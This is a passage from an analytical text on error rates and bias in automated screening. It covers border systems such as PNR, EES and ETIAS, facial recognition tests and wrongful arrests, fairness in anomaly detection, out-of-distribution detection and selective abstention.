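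The Court also required that criteria take account of exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances, and that they not discriminate directly or indirectly. The requirement to consider exonerating circumstances may be the most useful part of the judgment for a traveller unlike those in the training data. Criteria that treat a roundabout route as suspicious should also account for whether the traveller could legally have taken the direct one. This is hard to establish from booking data alone, so the reviewer has to do much of the checking.

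A human must review every match individually. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025), the unit must not pass on a match if the review finds nothing that could justify a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. The board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, also argues that the facts used to target travellers must meet this standard before the screening starts. The law does not define "reasonable suspicion" as a probability, but few patterns could meet the standard if it required even a 10% chance of guilt.

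The Court also did not say how many false matches would be too many, although it treated them as a possible obstacle to the system's proportionality (Verdict commentary on Verfassungsblog, 2023).

The law also makes it harder to measure errors by group. The directive prohibits units from processing data that reveal ethnic origin or religion, and the board concludes from the judgment that units can't keep everyone's records beyond six months. Germany automatically deleted about 586 million records in 2025. These rules protect travellers' privacy and stop officials from using ethnicity as a criterion. But a unit checking whether a pattern wrongly flagged one ethnic group more often than another would need another source of data, such as a study with volunteers.

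In March 2025, almost three years after the judgment, the European Data Protection Board still found a "substantial lack of implementation efforts" across the member states.

### Wrong records in the Entry/Exit System

Some border flags result from counting days, not from mistaken identity or prediction. The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES), in full operation since 10 April 2026, records when visitors from outside the EU enter and leave, and has replaced most passport stamps. British and American tourists may spend up to 90 days in any 180-day period in the Schengen area, and the system flags those who appear to have stayed longer.

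In October 2026 a border guard at Marseille airport told the British novelist Jojo Moyes that she had overstayed. Moyes had spent 23 days in Europe in the previous six months, according to Pasola's report for the consumer organisation Which?, *Flawed EU border checks threaten author Jojo Moyes with two-year travel ban*. The system had not correctly logged her departure from Portugal in May, so it kept counting days after she had left. A senior officer warned her that she could face a €10,000 fine and a two-year ban if she came back before correcting the record.

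The rule was clear, and the system applied it correctly to a false record. Better calibration or more data about similar travellers would not have helped. After long queues in the summer, the EU let airports suspend the EES and use an older system instead. The record may have been false because exits registered in the older system did not reach the EES.

Dozens of Which? readers described similar problems. One couple's exits through Bilbao were missing. Another traveller had entered through the Channel Tunnel without an EES record and was held for two hours by guards on the border between Serbia and Romania. Complaints continued into December, when *We've been wrongly flagged in France as 90-day EES overstayers* (Rowland, 2026) collected accounts from visitors to France. The warning in *EES errors could see thousands of travellers incorrectly flagged as overstayers* (Which? and Euronews,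 2026) is plausible, given how many people cross these borders, but dozens of complaints don't amount to a measured error rate.

A simple consistency check could catch some of these errors. Moyes was flagged while leaving France, although her record showed her in the Schengen area since May. If the system had also logged her arrival in France that October, it held two entries with no exit between them, so a record must be missing. Such a contradiction shows that the traveller's day count is unreliable and that someone should look into it before threatening her with a ban. It doesn't prove her innocent, because she might have overstayed and then left unrecorded.

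The traveller has to prove the error. The travel publisher Frommer's reported in *Europe's New Entry/Exit System Could Ban and Fine You* that the novelist Moyes had hired an immigration lawyer, and that Portugal wanted a lawyer-certified copy of her passport and proof of her exit, such as a boarding card. Moyes flew home and can probably find these, but someone who left by car or on a night bus may have no proof of exit.

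### Travel authorisations and surveillance towers

These errors could also affect travellers whose own records are correct. The EU scheduled another system, the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), to start in the last quarter of 2026. It requires people who don't need a visa to apply online before they travel. Software checks each application against police and border databases, a watchlist and a set of screening rules, and approves it automatically if nothing matches.

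The screening rules combine an applicant's age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. Under the ETIAS regulation, officials choose the risky combinations partly from EES statistics that show abnormal rates of overstaying in particular groups. After a match, a national office must assess the application individually and can't refuse it just because it matched a rule.

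A visitor whose exit isn't recorded will eventually look like an overstayer. Suppose that 1% of visitors in each of two groups actually overstay. One group mostly leaves through airports that fail to record 0.2% of exits, and the other mostly leaves through land crossings that fail to record 2%. The recorded overstay rates will be about 1.2% and 3%, and the second group will seem two and a half times as risky because of the exits it uses.

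Small groups can also have extreme rates by chance. If 50 people with a certain combination of traits visit in a year and each has a 2% chance of overstaying, there is an 8% chance that three or more will overstay, at least three times the expected number. With thousands of possible combinations, officials could find many groups that look "abnormal" only by chance. They can guard against this by requiring a minimum group size, but an unrepresented group would then provide no usable statistics.

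The United States uses automated surveillance towers between border posts. Their radar and cameras detect movement, and software classifies it as a person, a vehicle or an animal before alerting an agent. No public test appears to give the towers' error rates. A useful test would report the share of real crossings they miss and the number of false alarms per hour, because there is no fixed number of innocent people from which to calculate a false alarm rate per person. Even a correct detection shows only that a person is there, and ranchers, hikers and members of the Tohono O'odham Nation, whose land lies along the Arizona border, all have ordinary reasons to be there.

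### How face matching works

Face-matching software converts each photograph into a list of numbers that describes the face, then compares two lists to calculate a similarity score. A higher score means greater measured similarity, but a score of 55 does not mean a 55% chance that the faces belong to the same person. In live facial recognition, a camera films people in the street, and the software compares each face with every face on a watchlist. It alerts an officer if the highest score reaches a threshold.

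The false positive identification rate is the share of passes by people not on the watchlist that trigger an alert. It depends on the threshold and the length of the list. If a single comparison has a chance *p* of giving a false match and the list has *N* faces, the rate is roughly *N* × *p*, as long as the result is small, so a list ten times as long gives about ten times as many false alerts.

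The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) measured this for one product. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used video of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff in 2022. Each volunteer walked past about ten times among the ordinary crowd. To count false alerts, the testers compared the volunteers' faces with about 180,000 custody photographs of other people.

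| Threshold | Listed people recognised | False alerts with 180,000 faces | Expected false alerts with 18,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 cut false alerts by 96% and lowered the recognition rate by 7 percentage points. At 55, a setting some police deployments have used, about one comparison in 100 million went wrong.

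That is impressive, but in a large crowd even a low error rate produces false alerts. On one of the test days, about 24,000 people passed the cameras on Oxford Street in seven hours. With 18,000 faces on the list and a threshold of 55, police could expect about four false alerts. If ten wanted people had also walked past, the system would have recognised about nine, and roughly a third of the alerts would have been wrong. With only one wanted person, about four in five would have been wrong.

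### Whose faces the tests covered

At a threshold of 50, the false alert rate differed significantly between groups. With the full list of 180,000 faces, it was 1.71% for Black volunteers, 0.20% for Asian volunteers and zero for white volunteers. For Black women it was 2.67%. Scaled to a list of 18,000, the rate for Black women would be about 1 in 375, well above the maximum of 1 in 1,000 that British police guidance suggests for most situations. The laboratory therefore judged the system "not equitable" at this setting.

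The laboratory judged the system equitable at a threshold of 55 because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. But only seven false alerts remained at that threshold, from two Black people and one Asian person, and the laboratory acknowledged that this was too few to reveal a difference between groups. The group averages also imply that one Black woman set off five of the seven, on half of her ten walks, presumably because she resembled someone on the watchlist. A rate of 1 in 5,700 may therefore mean that the system repeatedly flags a few people, rather than that everyone shares a small risk equally.

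The test compared only Asian, Black and white people, whom the laboratory chose because they are the largest groups in both the population and the arrest records. It gave no separate rate for another 24 volunteers classed as "Mixed and Other". None of them set off a false alert at 55, but with so few people tested, as many as 12% of such people could still be prone to false alerts. The three main categories are also broad. Indian and Vietnamese Londoners would both count as Asian, so the category's error rate could hide a large difference between them.

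A person's risk of a false alert also depends on who is on the watchlist. Someone from a small community might rarely set off an alert on an ordinary police list, because few people on it look like her, but might do so often on a list made up mostly of suspects from her own region. The laboratory's list contained equal numbers of Asian, Black and white faces, so a police force can't infer her risk on either list from the laboratory's figures.

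### A higher threshold and its reversal

British police also use facial recognition after a crime. They compare a picture of a suspect, perhaps from a shop's camera, with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. If the software matches the wrong photograph, suspicion falls on an innocent person who may have been nowhere near the camera.

The National Physical Laboratory also tested this software. At a low threshold, pictures of white people who were not in the database produced a false match 0.04% of the time. The rate was 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, about 100 and 140 times as high. This test also covered only the three largest ethnic groupings.

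*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, draws on documents obtained from the National Police Chiefs' Council. It reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The council ordered a higher threshold for a match, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads and that a once effective tactic now gave "results of limited benefit". The council reversed its order the following month.

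Police reasonably argue that a possible match is meant to be only a lead, and that detectives can discard a bad one. Some of the lost matches were surely correct, and victims are also harmed when an assault goes unsolved. The Home Office also stresses that trained officers review the results before anyone acts on them.

But the drop from 56% to 14% doesn't measure how many useful leads the police lost. If most of the lost matches were false, the higher threshold saved detectives wasted work and protected innocent people from suspicion. In the Corsight test, raising the threshold from 50 to 60 removed 19 of 21 false alerts and reduced recognition only from 92% to 87%. That test used different software and better pictures than many crime scenes provide, so the police may have lost a larger share of true matches. They could have measured this loss by checking a sample of the lost matches against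 cases they had since solved, but the published account includes no such check.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, questioned whether the technology was useful only if its users accepted racial and gender bias. He called convenience a weak reason to override fundamental rights. He also argued that false matches divert police resources, an objection based on the police's own goals.

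The public had not known enough to comment either. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

The Home Office said in December 2025 that it had bought a replacement algorithm, would test it early in 2026 and expected to start using it that year. It said the new software had no statistically significant bias. As the Corsight results show, such a finding can mean either that the software treats groups alike or that the test recorded too few errors to tell.

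### From a match to an arrest

Wilding and Boffey found that British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match. Live facial recognition cameras have led to wrongful stops. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, says police in London held him for 30 minutes while he proved that he was not the man on their watchlist.

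In the United States, some people have been jailed after false face matches. In 2018 a thief took several watches from a shop in Detroit. Police had a blurry still from the shop's video, and a search of official photographs returned an old driving-licence picture of Robert Williams, a Black man who had not been there. A detective put the picture in a photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who chose Williams. She had seen the video but had not witnessed the theft. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and kept him in custody for about 30 hours.

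The line-up added very little to the software's match, although it looked like a second piece of evidence. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and anyone comparing his photograph with that video was likely to pick him for the same reason. A good check would have used something unrelated to his face, such as his whereabouts that day.

Angela Lipps, a white grandmother from Tennessee, spent much longer in jail. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a false military identity card to take money from banks. Face-matching software linked pictures of the woman to Lipps, and a detective thought her features, build and hair matched. Officers arrested Lipps in July 2025. She was in jail for more than five months before prosecutors dropped the charges. They did so after bank records, which already existed when she was arrested,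 showed she had been over a thousand miles away in Tennessee.

A low error rate for white faces gave Lipps little protection, partly because such searches cover so many photographs. Even software that wrongly matches only 1 pair of faces in 100 million, as Corsight's did at a threshold of 55, would return at least one false match in about one in six searches of 19 million photographs.

### Face matching by immigration officers

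Since 2025, US immigration officers have carried a face-matching app called Mobile Fortify on their phones. An officer photographs a person in the street, and the app searches government photographs for a match and returns a name and immigration records. News reports put the collection at about 200 million images. At Corsight's error rate, a search that large would return about two false matches for every face searched. The app uses different software and may apply a much stricter threshold, so its own error rate may be different. The calculation still shows why the app's threshold and error rates matter, but no public test appears to give either.

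According to an official's later testimony, officers scanned the same woman twice during a 2025 raid in Oregon and the app returned two different names, at least one of which had to be wrong. A single case can't show how often such errors happen, and officers may never discover others if they don't scan a person again or check the result some other way.

Officers may also have little reason to check the app's matches. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said that immigration officials had told his committee that they treated a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an officer could disregard a birth certificate showing US citizenship. If officers follow that policy, a citizen whom the app confuses with someone else can't rely on her birth certificate to prove her citizenship, as she normally could. If the government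 has few photographs of a person's family, the app may find no match for her at all. An officer would then have to decide whether the missing match means that she is in the country illegally or only that the government has no picture of her.

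## Measuring how unusual a person is, as a sign of threat or as a reason for doubt

Anomaly detectors and out-of-distribution detectors both measure how far a person lies from the rest of the data, often in nearly the same way. Developers of screening software have to choose how to interpret that distance. They can treat an unusual person as suspicious and investigate, as in anomaly detection, or distrust the model's score because the model has little basis for it, as in out-of-distribution detection.

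The local outlier factor, a widely used measure, serves both purposes. It measures how isolated a person is in the data compared with their nearest neighbours. P and Abraham (2020), in *Fair Outlier Detection*, quote a classic definition of outliers as observations that "deviate so much from other observations as to arouse suspicion". They suggest that airport immigration officers and police might use such methods to choose people for checks. *FairNet* (2025), by contrast, uses the local outlier factor to find members of rare groups and correct a model's errors about them. In a test on celebrity portraits, this raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 77.9% to 81.9%, while overall accuracy stayed at 95.8%.

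FairNet's detector flagged 74% of the minority cases and 8% of the others. At those rates, if a group made up 2% of the population, only about one in six of the people flagged would belong to it. These errors do little harm when a flag leads to an adjustment to a model, but they would matter a great deal if it led to an interrogation.

Unusualness is evidence of a threat only if people who pose a threat look unusual more often than innocent people do. Suppose 60% of fraudsters and 3% of honest customers look unusual, which gives a likelihood ratio of 20. If 1 customer in 1,000 is a fraudster, an unusual customer has about a 2% chance of being one. But if the software rates everyone in a small immigrant community as unusual, honest or not, the ratio for its members is 1, and the rating adds no evidence against them.

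Anomaly detection is still useful because it needs no record of past fraud, so it avoids the problem of selective labels and can catch schemes that investigators have never seen. It works better when a bank compares a customer with her own past activity, since a sudden purchase abroad may mean that someone has stolen her card. The bank has no such history for a newcomer, so it has to compare her with other people.

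### Why a harmless group gets high scores

A simple anomaly detector measures the distance from each person to, say, her fifth-nearest neighbour in the data. Suppose a bank has 980 majority customers and 20 from a small group. In each group, monthly spending is spread evenly over a range of £980. The two groups differ so much in other ways, such as where they shop, that each customer's nearest neighbours are in her own group.

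Majority customers are then £1 apart and small-group customers £49 apart. A typical majority customer's fifth-nearest neighbour is £3 away, while a typical small-group customer's is £147 away. A majority fraudster who spends £100 more than any other majority customer would have a fifth-nearest neighbour £104 away. If the bank investigates the 20 highest scores, it will investigate the entire small group and miss the fraudster.

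The local outlier factor corrects for this by using relative density:

LOF(*x*) = average density around *x*'s neighbours / density around *x*

Density here is roughly one divided by the average distance to the nearest neighbours. Members of the small group have neighbours as widely spaced as they are, so they score about 1, while the fraudster scores about 29. But the correction depends on how many neighbours the bank uses. If it uses 50 instead of 5, each member of the small group has only 19 fellow members to count. The other 31 neighbours must come from the densely packed majority, so the whole group gets high scores again.

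Another common method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the record *x* and the rebuilt version *G*(*x*):

*s*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *G*(*x*)‖²

In the crudest version, the network reconstructs everyone as the same typical person. Suppose customers in the majority send none of their income abroad and those in the small group send 50%. The single value with the lowest total squared error is the average, 1%. A majority customer then has an error of 1² = 1, and a small-group customer has an error of 49² = 2,401. A fraudster who sends 20% abroad has an error of only 19² = 361.

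More generally, if a group makes up a share *p* of the data and differs from the majority by *d*, its members' error is (1 − *p*)²*d*² and the majority's is *p*²*d*². When the two groups are the same size, both errors are 0.25*d*². If the group shrinks to 2% of the data, its error rises to 0.96*d*² and the majority's falls almost to zero, although nobody has changed their behaviour. Rarity alone isn't enough to raise the error, because a group with a *d* of zero gets ordinary scores however small it is.

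### Group size and poor compression

In *FAIROD*, Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2021) found the same pattern in a simulation with two groups. As they shrank one group relative to the other, the smaller group's outlier scores rose and the detector flagged its members comparatively more often. They warned that this can start a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing.

However, the effect depends on the detector. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, simulated two groups of 1,000 people with equal shares of real outliers, then removed up to 80% of one group. An autoencoder flagged the smaller group too often. So did an isolation forest, which scores people by how few random cuts of the data separate them from everyone else. The local outlier factor flagged the smaller group less often, because its real outliers no longer stood out from its thinly scattered ordinary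 members. A bank's choice of software could therefore determine whether it flags too many innocent people in a small community or misses the criminals there.

In another simulation by Ding and colleagues, some members of one group disguised some of their features to resemble the other group, as people who fear discrimination might. This split their own group into many small clusters. When enough people did it, the local outlier factor flagged only members of that group. The researchers conclude that natural differences between groups, such as one being more varied than the other, can produce unfair results even without faulty data. All of these results come from simulated people, so they show what can happen but not how often.

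Livanos and Davidson (2024), in *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, applied two anomaly detectors to two collections of real photographs, about 63,000 pictures of well-known people in all, with 111 labels for traits such as beards, hats and age. They counted a result as fair if a group and everyone else were flagged at rates within 20% of each other. More than 70% of the results were fair, and fewer than 2% of the groups were treated unfairly by both detectors in both collections. An autoencoder flagged bearded people more than three times as often as others in one collection, but only 6% more often in the other.

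They then looked for the cause and found that unfair flagging correlated most strongly with poor compression, meaning that the network rebuilt a group's pictures badly. Distracting features such as hats ranked second, wrong labels third, and the group's size last. This fits the formula above, in which the error depends on how different a group is as well as how rare. But the finding is partly circular for the autoencoder, because its anomaly score is the reconstruction error, so a group whose pictures it rebuilds badly is bound to get high scores. The result still suggests that a developer can't find the groups at risk just by listing the smallest ones.

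### Corrections and their costs

The Dutch student-grant checks showed that deleting ethnicity or nationality from the data does not solve the problem, and *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (2026) describes this limitation as well documented. Researchers have therefore proposed corrections that use group membership directly.

P and Abraham adjust the local outlier factor by shortening the measured neighbour distance of people whose neighbours mostly belong to other groups. To avoid overcorrecting, they make the reduction proportional to the group's share of the data. A group that makes up 2% of the data gets a tenth of the reduction that a 20% group would get with equally mixed neighbours, so the people most at risk may get little help. The method also requires using each person's group membership to score them, which Shekhar and colleagues point out is unlawful in some settings.

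Their own method, FairOD, uses group membership only during training. It trains an autoencoder to minimise three quantities at once:

*L* = α × reconstruction error + (1 − α) × link between score and group + γ × change in ranking within each group

The middle term pushes the detector to flag the same share of each group. The last term keeps each group's ranking close to the original detector's, so that the detector doesn't equalize the shares by flagging people at random. In tests on six datasets, FairOD made flag rates nearly equal and detected outliers about as well as the original. The smaller group made up a fifth of each dataset, so these tests are weak evidence of how FairOD would work for a group that makes up 2% of the data.

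FairOD also assumes that the original ranking within each group is right. If the original detector ranked refugees by how little they resembled other customers, FairOD would flag fewer refugees but might still flag the wrong ones. An agency also can't use the flagged people to estimate how common fraud is. Shekhar and colleagues prove that if a detector does better than chance and flags groups equally, then in at least one group the share of real cases among those flagged must exceed the group's true base rate.

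Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups*, argue that earlier anomaly detectors designed to be fair still wrongly flag ordinary members of the rarer group. They tested several detectors, including their own, FairAD, and an earlier one, FairSVDD, on two collections of handwritten digits, with the rarer collection standing in for a minority. Each detector flagged 1,200 images.

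| Detector | Flags on the rarer group | Wrong | Flags on the larger group | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairOD | 216 | 84% | 984 | 88% |
| FairSVDD | 776 | 74% | 424 | 31% |
| FairAD | 391 | 37% | 809 | 22% |

FairOD treated the two groups almost equally here, but most of its flags in each group were wrong. FairAD did much better, although its flags on the rarer group were still more likely to be wrong. One part of FairAD gives the rarer group's reconstruction error more weight in training, and another pulls the two groups' compressed records closer together.

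Giving the small group extra weight does harm if the network can't learn both groups' habits. In the example of money sent abroad, weighting the two groups equally would move the typical value from 1% to 25%. Every honest customer would then have an error of 625, while the fraudster who sends 20% would have an error of 25 and look more normal than any of them. A more flexible network could avoid this by learning both patterns, but only if the small group has enough members to learn from.

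### Unusualness as a reason to doubt the score

Out-of-distribution detectors use similar calculations to warn that a model may be out of its depth. Four kinds are common.

The simplest measure uses the model's highest predicted probability, max *p*(*c* | *x*), where *c* ranges over the possible answers. If a fraud model gives an applicant a 34% chance of being a fraudster, its highest probability is 66%, for "honest". A bank might treat anything below 70% as doubtful, which would include this prediction but not a fraud score of 97%.

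Another kind measures distance between features, which are the numbers that a neural network calculates from an input just before it gives its answer. For an input with features *e*(*x*), the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is:

*D*(*x*) = min over *c* of (*e*(*x*) − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*e*(*x*) − *μ*_c)

Here *μ*_c is the average for class *c*, and Σ describes how much the features normally vary. With one feature, the distance is the squared number of standard deviations from the average, so someone three standard deviations away gets a distance of 9.

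Density methods estimate *p*(*x*), which is how common records like *x* are in the training data, and warn when it is low. Ensemble methods train several models and check whether they disagree. They split the total uncertainty into two parts:

disagreement = *H*(average prediction) − average of *H*(each prediction)

The disagreement between models is the entropy, *H*, of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Entropy is 1 bit for a 50–50 prediction and 0 for a certain one. If four models all say 50%, the disagreement is 0, and the case looks like a coin toss. If two say 99% and two say 1%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement is 0.92 bits. Researchers use this disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

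### Confident about the strange, unsure about the familiar

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that these methods have a basic flaw. A classifier learns only the differences that help it choose between its own classes. If it tells cats from dogs by features that an airplane happens to share with one of them, it may label the airplane as that animal with great confidence. Its confidence measures how well an input fits one of the known labels, but not whether the input came from the same source as the training data.

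In one experiment, researchers trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two almost entirely overlapped. Mahalanobis distance, used on those features to detect the dogs as unfamiliar, had an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5.

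They also found the opposite mistake. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were unusually uncertain about ImageNet pictures that contained several objects. These pictures were familiar but had more than one reasonable label. The confidence-based methods distinguished them from pictures of new kinds of object with an AUROC of only around 0.6.

In tests of 14 image models, the warning threshold was set so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images passed too. If a bank's detector performed the same on 100,000 applicants, 2,000 of them from an unfamiliar population, it would warn about fewer than 800 of those 2,000. It would also warn about roughly 4,900 applicants from familiar populations, who would account for at least 86% of the warnings.

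The researchers tried several popular remedies. Larger models trained on more images did better, but even the largest still had more than 5% error that no method based on its features could remove. Outlier exposure trains a model to be unsure about a set of unusual examples. It improved detection on most tests with new kinds of object, but accuracy fell by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, such as noisy ones. A bank that used it might end up with more doubt about ordinary customers whose records are slightly untidy.

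Adding an "anything else" class worked only when the strange examples in training resembled the later ones. A model that learned this class from cups and skyscrapers could recognise bottles and cans as strange, but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to porcupines, one of its known classes. Likewise, training on refugees from one country as examples of unfamiliar people may do little to help a model recognise refugees from another country as unfamiliar.

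Adding familiar training data can weaken methods that use epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs, including ensembles. The extra data narrows the range of plausible models, so they disagree less, even about unfamiliar inputs. In a test of one such method, detection got worse as the training data grew. A bank that doubled its records of long-settled customers might therefore get fewer warnings about refugees without having learned anything about them.

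Density has a similar flaw, though it seems like a more direct approach. Suppose familiar measurements are normally distributed around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model of the familiar data rates 2 and −2 as equally strange. But 2 is about 7 times as likely under the unfamiliar distribution, while −2 is about 400 times as likely under the familiar one. The useful quantity is the ratio *p*(*x* | unfamiliar)/*p*(*x* | familiar). Zhang and Wischik also defend such ratios as a principled method in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. However, calculating one requires some knowledge of the unfamiliar population.

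### Replies to the criticism

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) reports that representing ignorance with sets of possible answers, instead of a single probability for each answer, detects unfamiliar inputs better than traditional approaches do. But the tests included telling photographs of everyday objects from pictures of house numbers, which differ far more obviously than an honest newcomer's bank record differs from a fraudster's.

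Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, responds to Li and colleagues more directly and shows that some bad results come from faulty tests. On a set of scanned documents, one detector had an AUROC of 0.326, much worse than guessing. The supposedly unfamiliar class, office memos, had been in the training data. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

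Balachandran presents this as complementing the criticism, not rebutting it. In 19 corrected settings, a classifier trained on labelled examples from both sources separated them with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector trained only on familiar data matched it. Still, the plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.937 on the memos, so a method can be useful even if it measures the wrong thing. But you can't tell from a good result on memos how well the detector will work on people outside its training data.

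### When nobody gets a warning

Hospital records are a better comparison for welfare and credit files than photographs, because they also mix numbers with categories. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested many kinds of uncertainty estimate on groups of patients unlike those in the training data, and almost none identified these groups convincingly. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023) cites evidence that detectors added to a model after training can do worse than random guessing on such records, because the model is overconfident about unfamiliar patients.

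A fraud model can be overconfident in the same way. Suppose 1% of a bank's past applicants were fraudsters, and the model has learned that each of four warning signs that the Federal Reserve describes, such as a short credit file, multiplies the odds of fraud by 6. The model would then put the odds of fraud for an honest refugee who shows all four signs at 1,296 to 99, which is a fraud score of about 93%.

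It is possible that none of the four detectors will flag her. Her highest probability is 93%, well above any reasonable threshold for doubt. If most past applicants with all four signs were fraudsters, her features are close to the average fraudster's, and the density of records like hers isn't especially low. The models in an ensemble trained on the same records will probably give her similar scores. An honest long-term customer with a score of 50% would be flagged, even though the bank may have thousands of records like his.

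Even with better software, a detector that uses only the recorded features must give the same answer for two people with identical records, even if one is a refugee and the other is an invented identity. To tell them apart, the bank needs other information, such as proof of when the refugee arrived. Detectors can still flag people whose records look unusual, for instance when a newcomer's foreign job title matches nothing in the data. A warning is therefore a good reason to have the model abstain or to pass the case to a human, but a score without a warning may still be wrong.

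### Checking what the system knows about a group

The most direct check is to test the system on members of the group whose true outcomes are known. To show with 95% confidence that the group's false positive rate is below 1%, a bank would need to test about 300 innocent members and find no false flags, even if the system had already done well on 100,000 majority customers.

As with overstay rates, some groups will look badly treated by chance, about 5 in every 100 at the usual 5% significance level. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a way to limit the expected share of false findings, but this method can't show whether a group with 12 members in the test is safe.

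A developer can also leave a known group out of training and check whether the detector flags its members as unfamiliar. *Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data* (2020) did this with emergency patients and with patients with planned admissions. The developer must remove the group from both the model's training data and the data used to fit the detector. Passing the test is encouraging, but the detector may still miss a group that differs in other ways.

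Where no outcomes exist for a group, a bank can still count how many past cases share an applicant's combination of features. Many programs check only whether each value falls within the normal range. A 40-year-old with a six-month credit file passes that check because the data contain plenty of 40-year-olds and plenty of six-month files, but most of those files may belong to 19-year-olds and perhaps only a dozen to people in their forties. The bank should count only cases with reliable outcomes, because it can't learn how common fraud is from a thousand applications that nobody investigated. It also has to choose which combinations matter, because ten features with five values each can combine in nearly 10 million ways.

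Even a good count of past cases with a person's features can mislead if every one of them was fraud, so it's important to know where the data came from. If a bank trained its model on applications from 2019 to 2022 and a refugee community began arriving in 2024, its staff know without an uncertainty score that the training data doesn't cover that community. A low uncertainty score shouldn't change their minds.

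If the bank has some records from the new community, it can train a separate classifier to recognise applicants who probably belong to it, even before it knows which of them are honest. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that detectors trained on labelled examples tend to do better than those trained without them, if the examples are accurate and cover the population well. The bank could then warn its staff that fraud scores for these applicants are unreliable. But the classifier would also identify refugees, and a less scrupulous bank could use its output to refuse them.

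## Abstaining when confidence is low

A system can abstain, giving no verdict, when a score looks doubtful. In papers published in 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when it should do so. The first paper was about machines that recognise written characters. Chow's rule is to abstain whenever even the best verdict would, on average, do more harm than abstaining.

Let *p* be the probability that a credit card applicant is a fraudster. Approving a fraudster costs *L*, refusing an honest applicant costs *H*, and a manual check costs *R*. The expected costs are then:

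- approve: *p* × *L*
- refuse: (1 − *p*) × *H*
- abstain and check: *R*

Abstaining is cheapest when:

*R*/*L* < *p* < 1 − *R*/*H*

If approving a fraudster costs the bank £5,000, refusing an honest applicant costs £1,000 and a check costs £100, the bank should abstain whenever *p* is between 2% and 90%. For the refugee with a score of 34%, the expected cost is £1,700 for approval, £660 for refusal and £100 for a check. If the bank could not abstain, it would refuse everyone above about 17%, including her. This assumes that the check is always right. A fallible check would add the cost of its mistakes to *R*.

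The rule also works only if *p* is accurate. The honest refugee who showed all four of the Federal Reserve's warning signs got a score of about 93%. At that score, refusal seems to cost only £70, so the bank would refuse her without a check.

The decision also depends on whose losses the bank counts. If it counts only its own £50 of lost profit, not the applicant's loss, refusing her can never cost more than £50, so a £100 check is never worth doing. The bank would refuse everyone with a score above about 1%.

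### Coverage and selective risk

Researchers call this kind of system a selective classifier. It usually abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases on which it gives a verdict, and selective risk is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. The invented figures below are for a bank whose system gives a verdict only when it is confident.

| | Majority | Small group | Everyone |
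|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Wrong if the system always gives a verdict | 380 (4%) | 140 (28%) | 520 (5.2%) |
| Confident verdicts | 9,000 | 300 | 9,300 |
| Coverage | 94.7% | 60% | 93% |
| Wrong confident verdicts | 180 | 90 | 270 |
| Selective risk | 2% | 30% | 2.9% |

Abstention has nearly halved the overall error rate. A manager who looked only at the last column would miss that members of the small group are far more likely to get no verdict, and that the verdicts they do get are slightly worse than before.

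### When abstention widens the gap

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained models on five real datasets in which a misleading shortcut works for most examples but fails for some groups. They then raised the confidence threshold below which the models abstained. Average accuracy on the remaining verdicts rose on all five datasets, but accuracy for the worst-served group often did not.

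| Dataset | Task | Misleading shortcut | Worst group's accuracy as abstention rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in portraits | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung | Medical device in the X-ray | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
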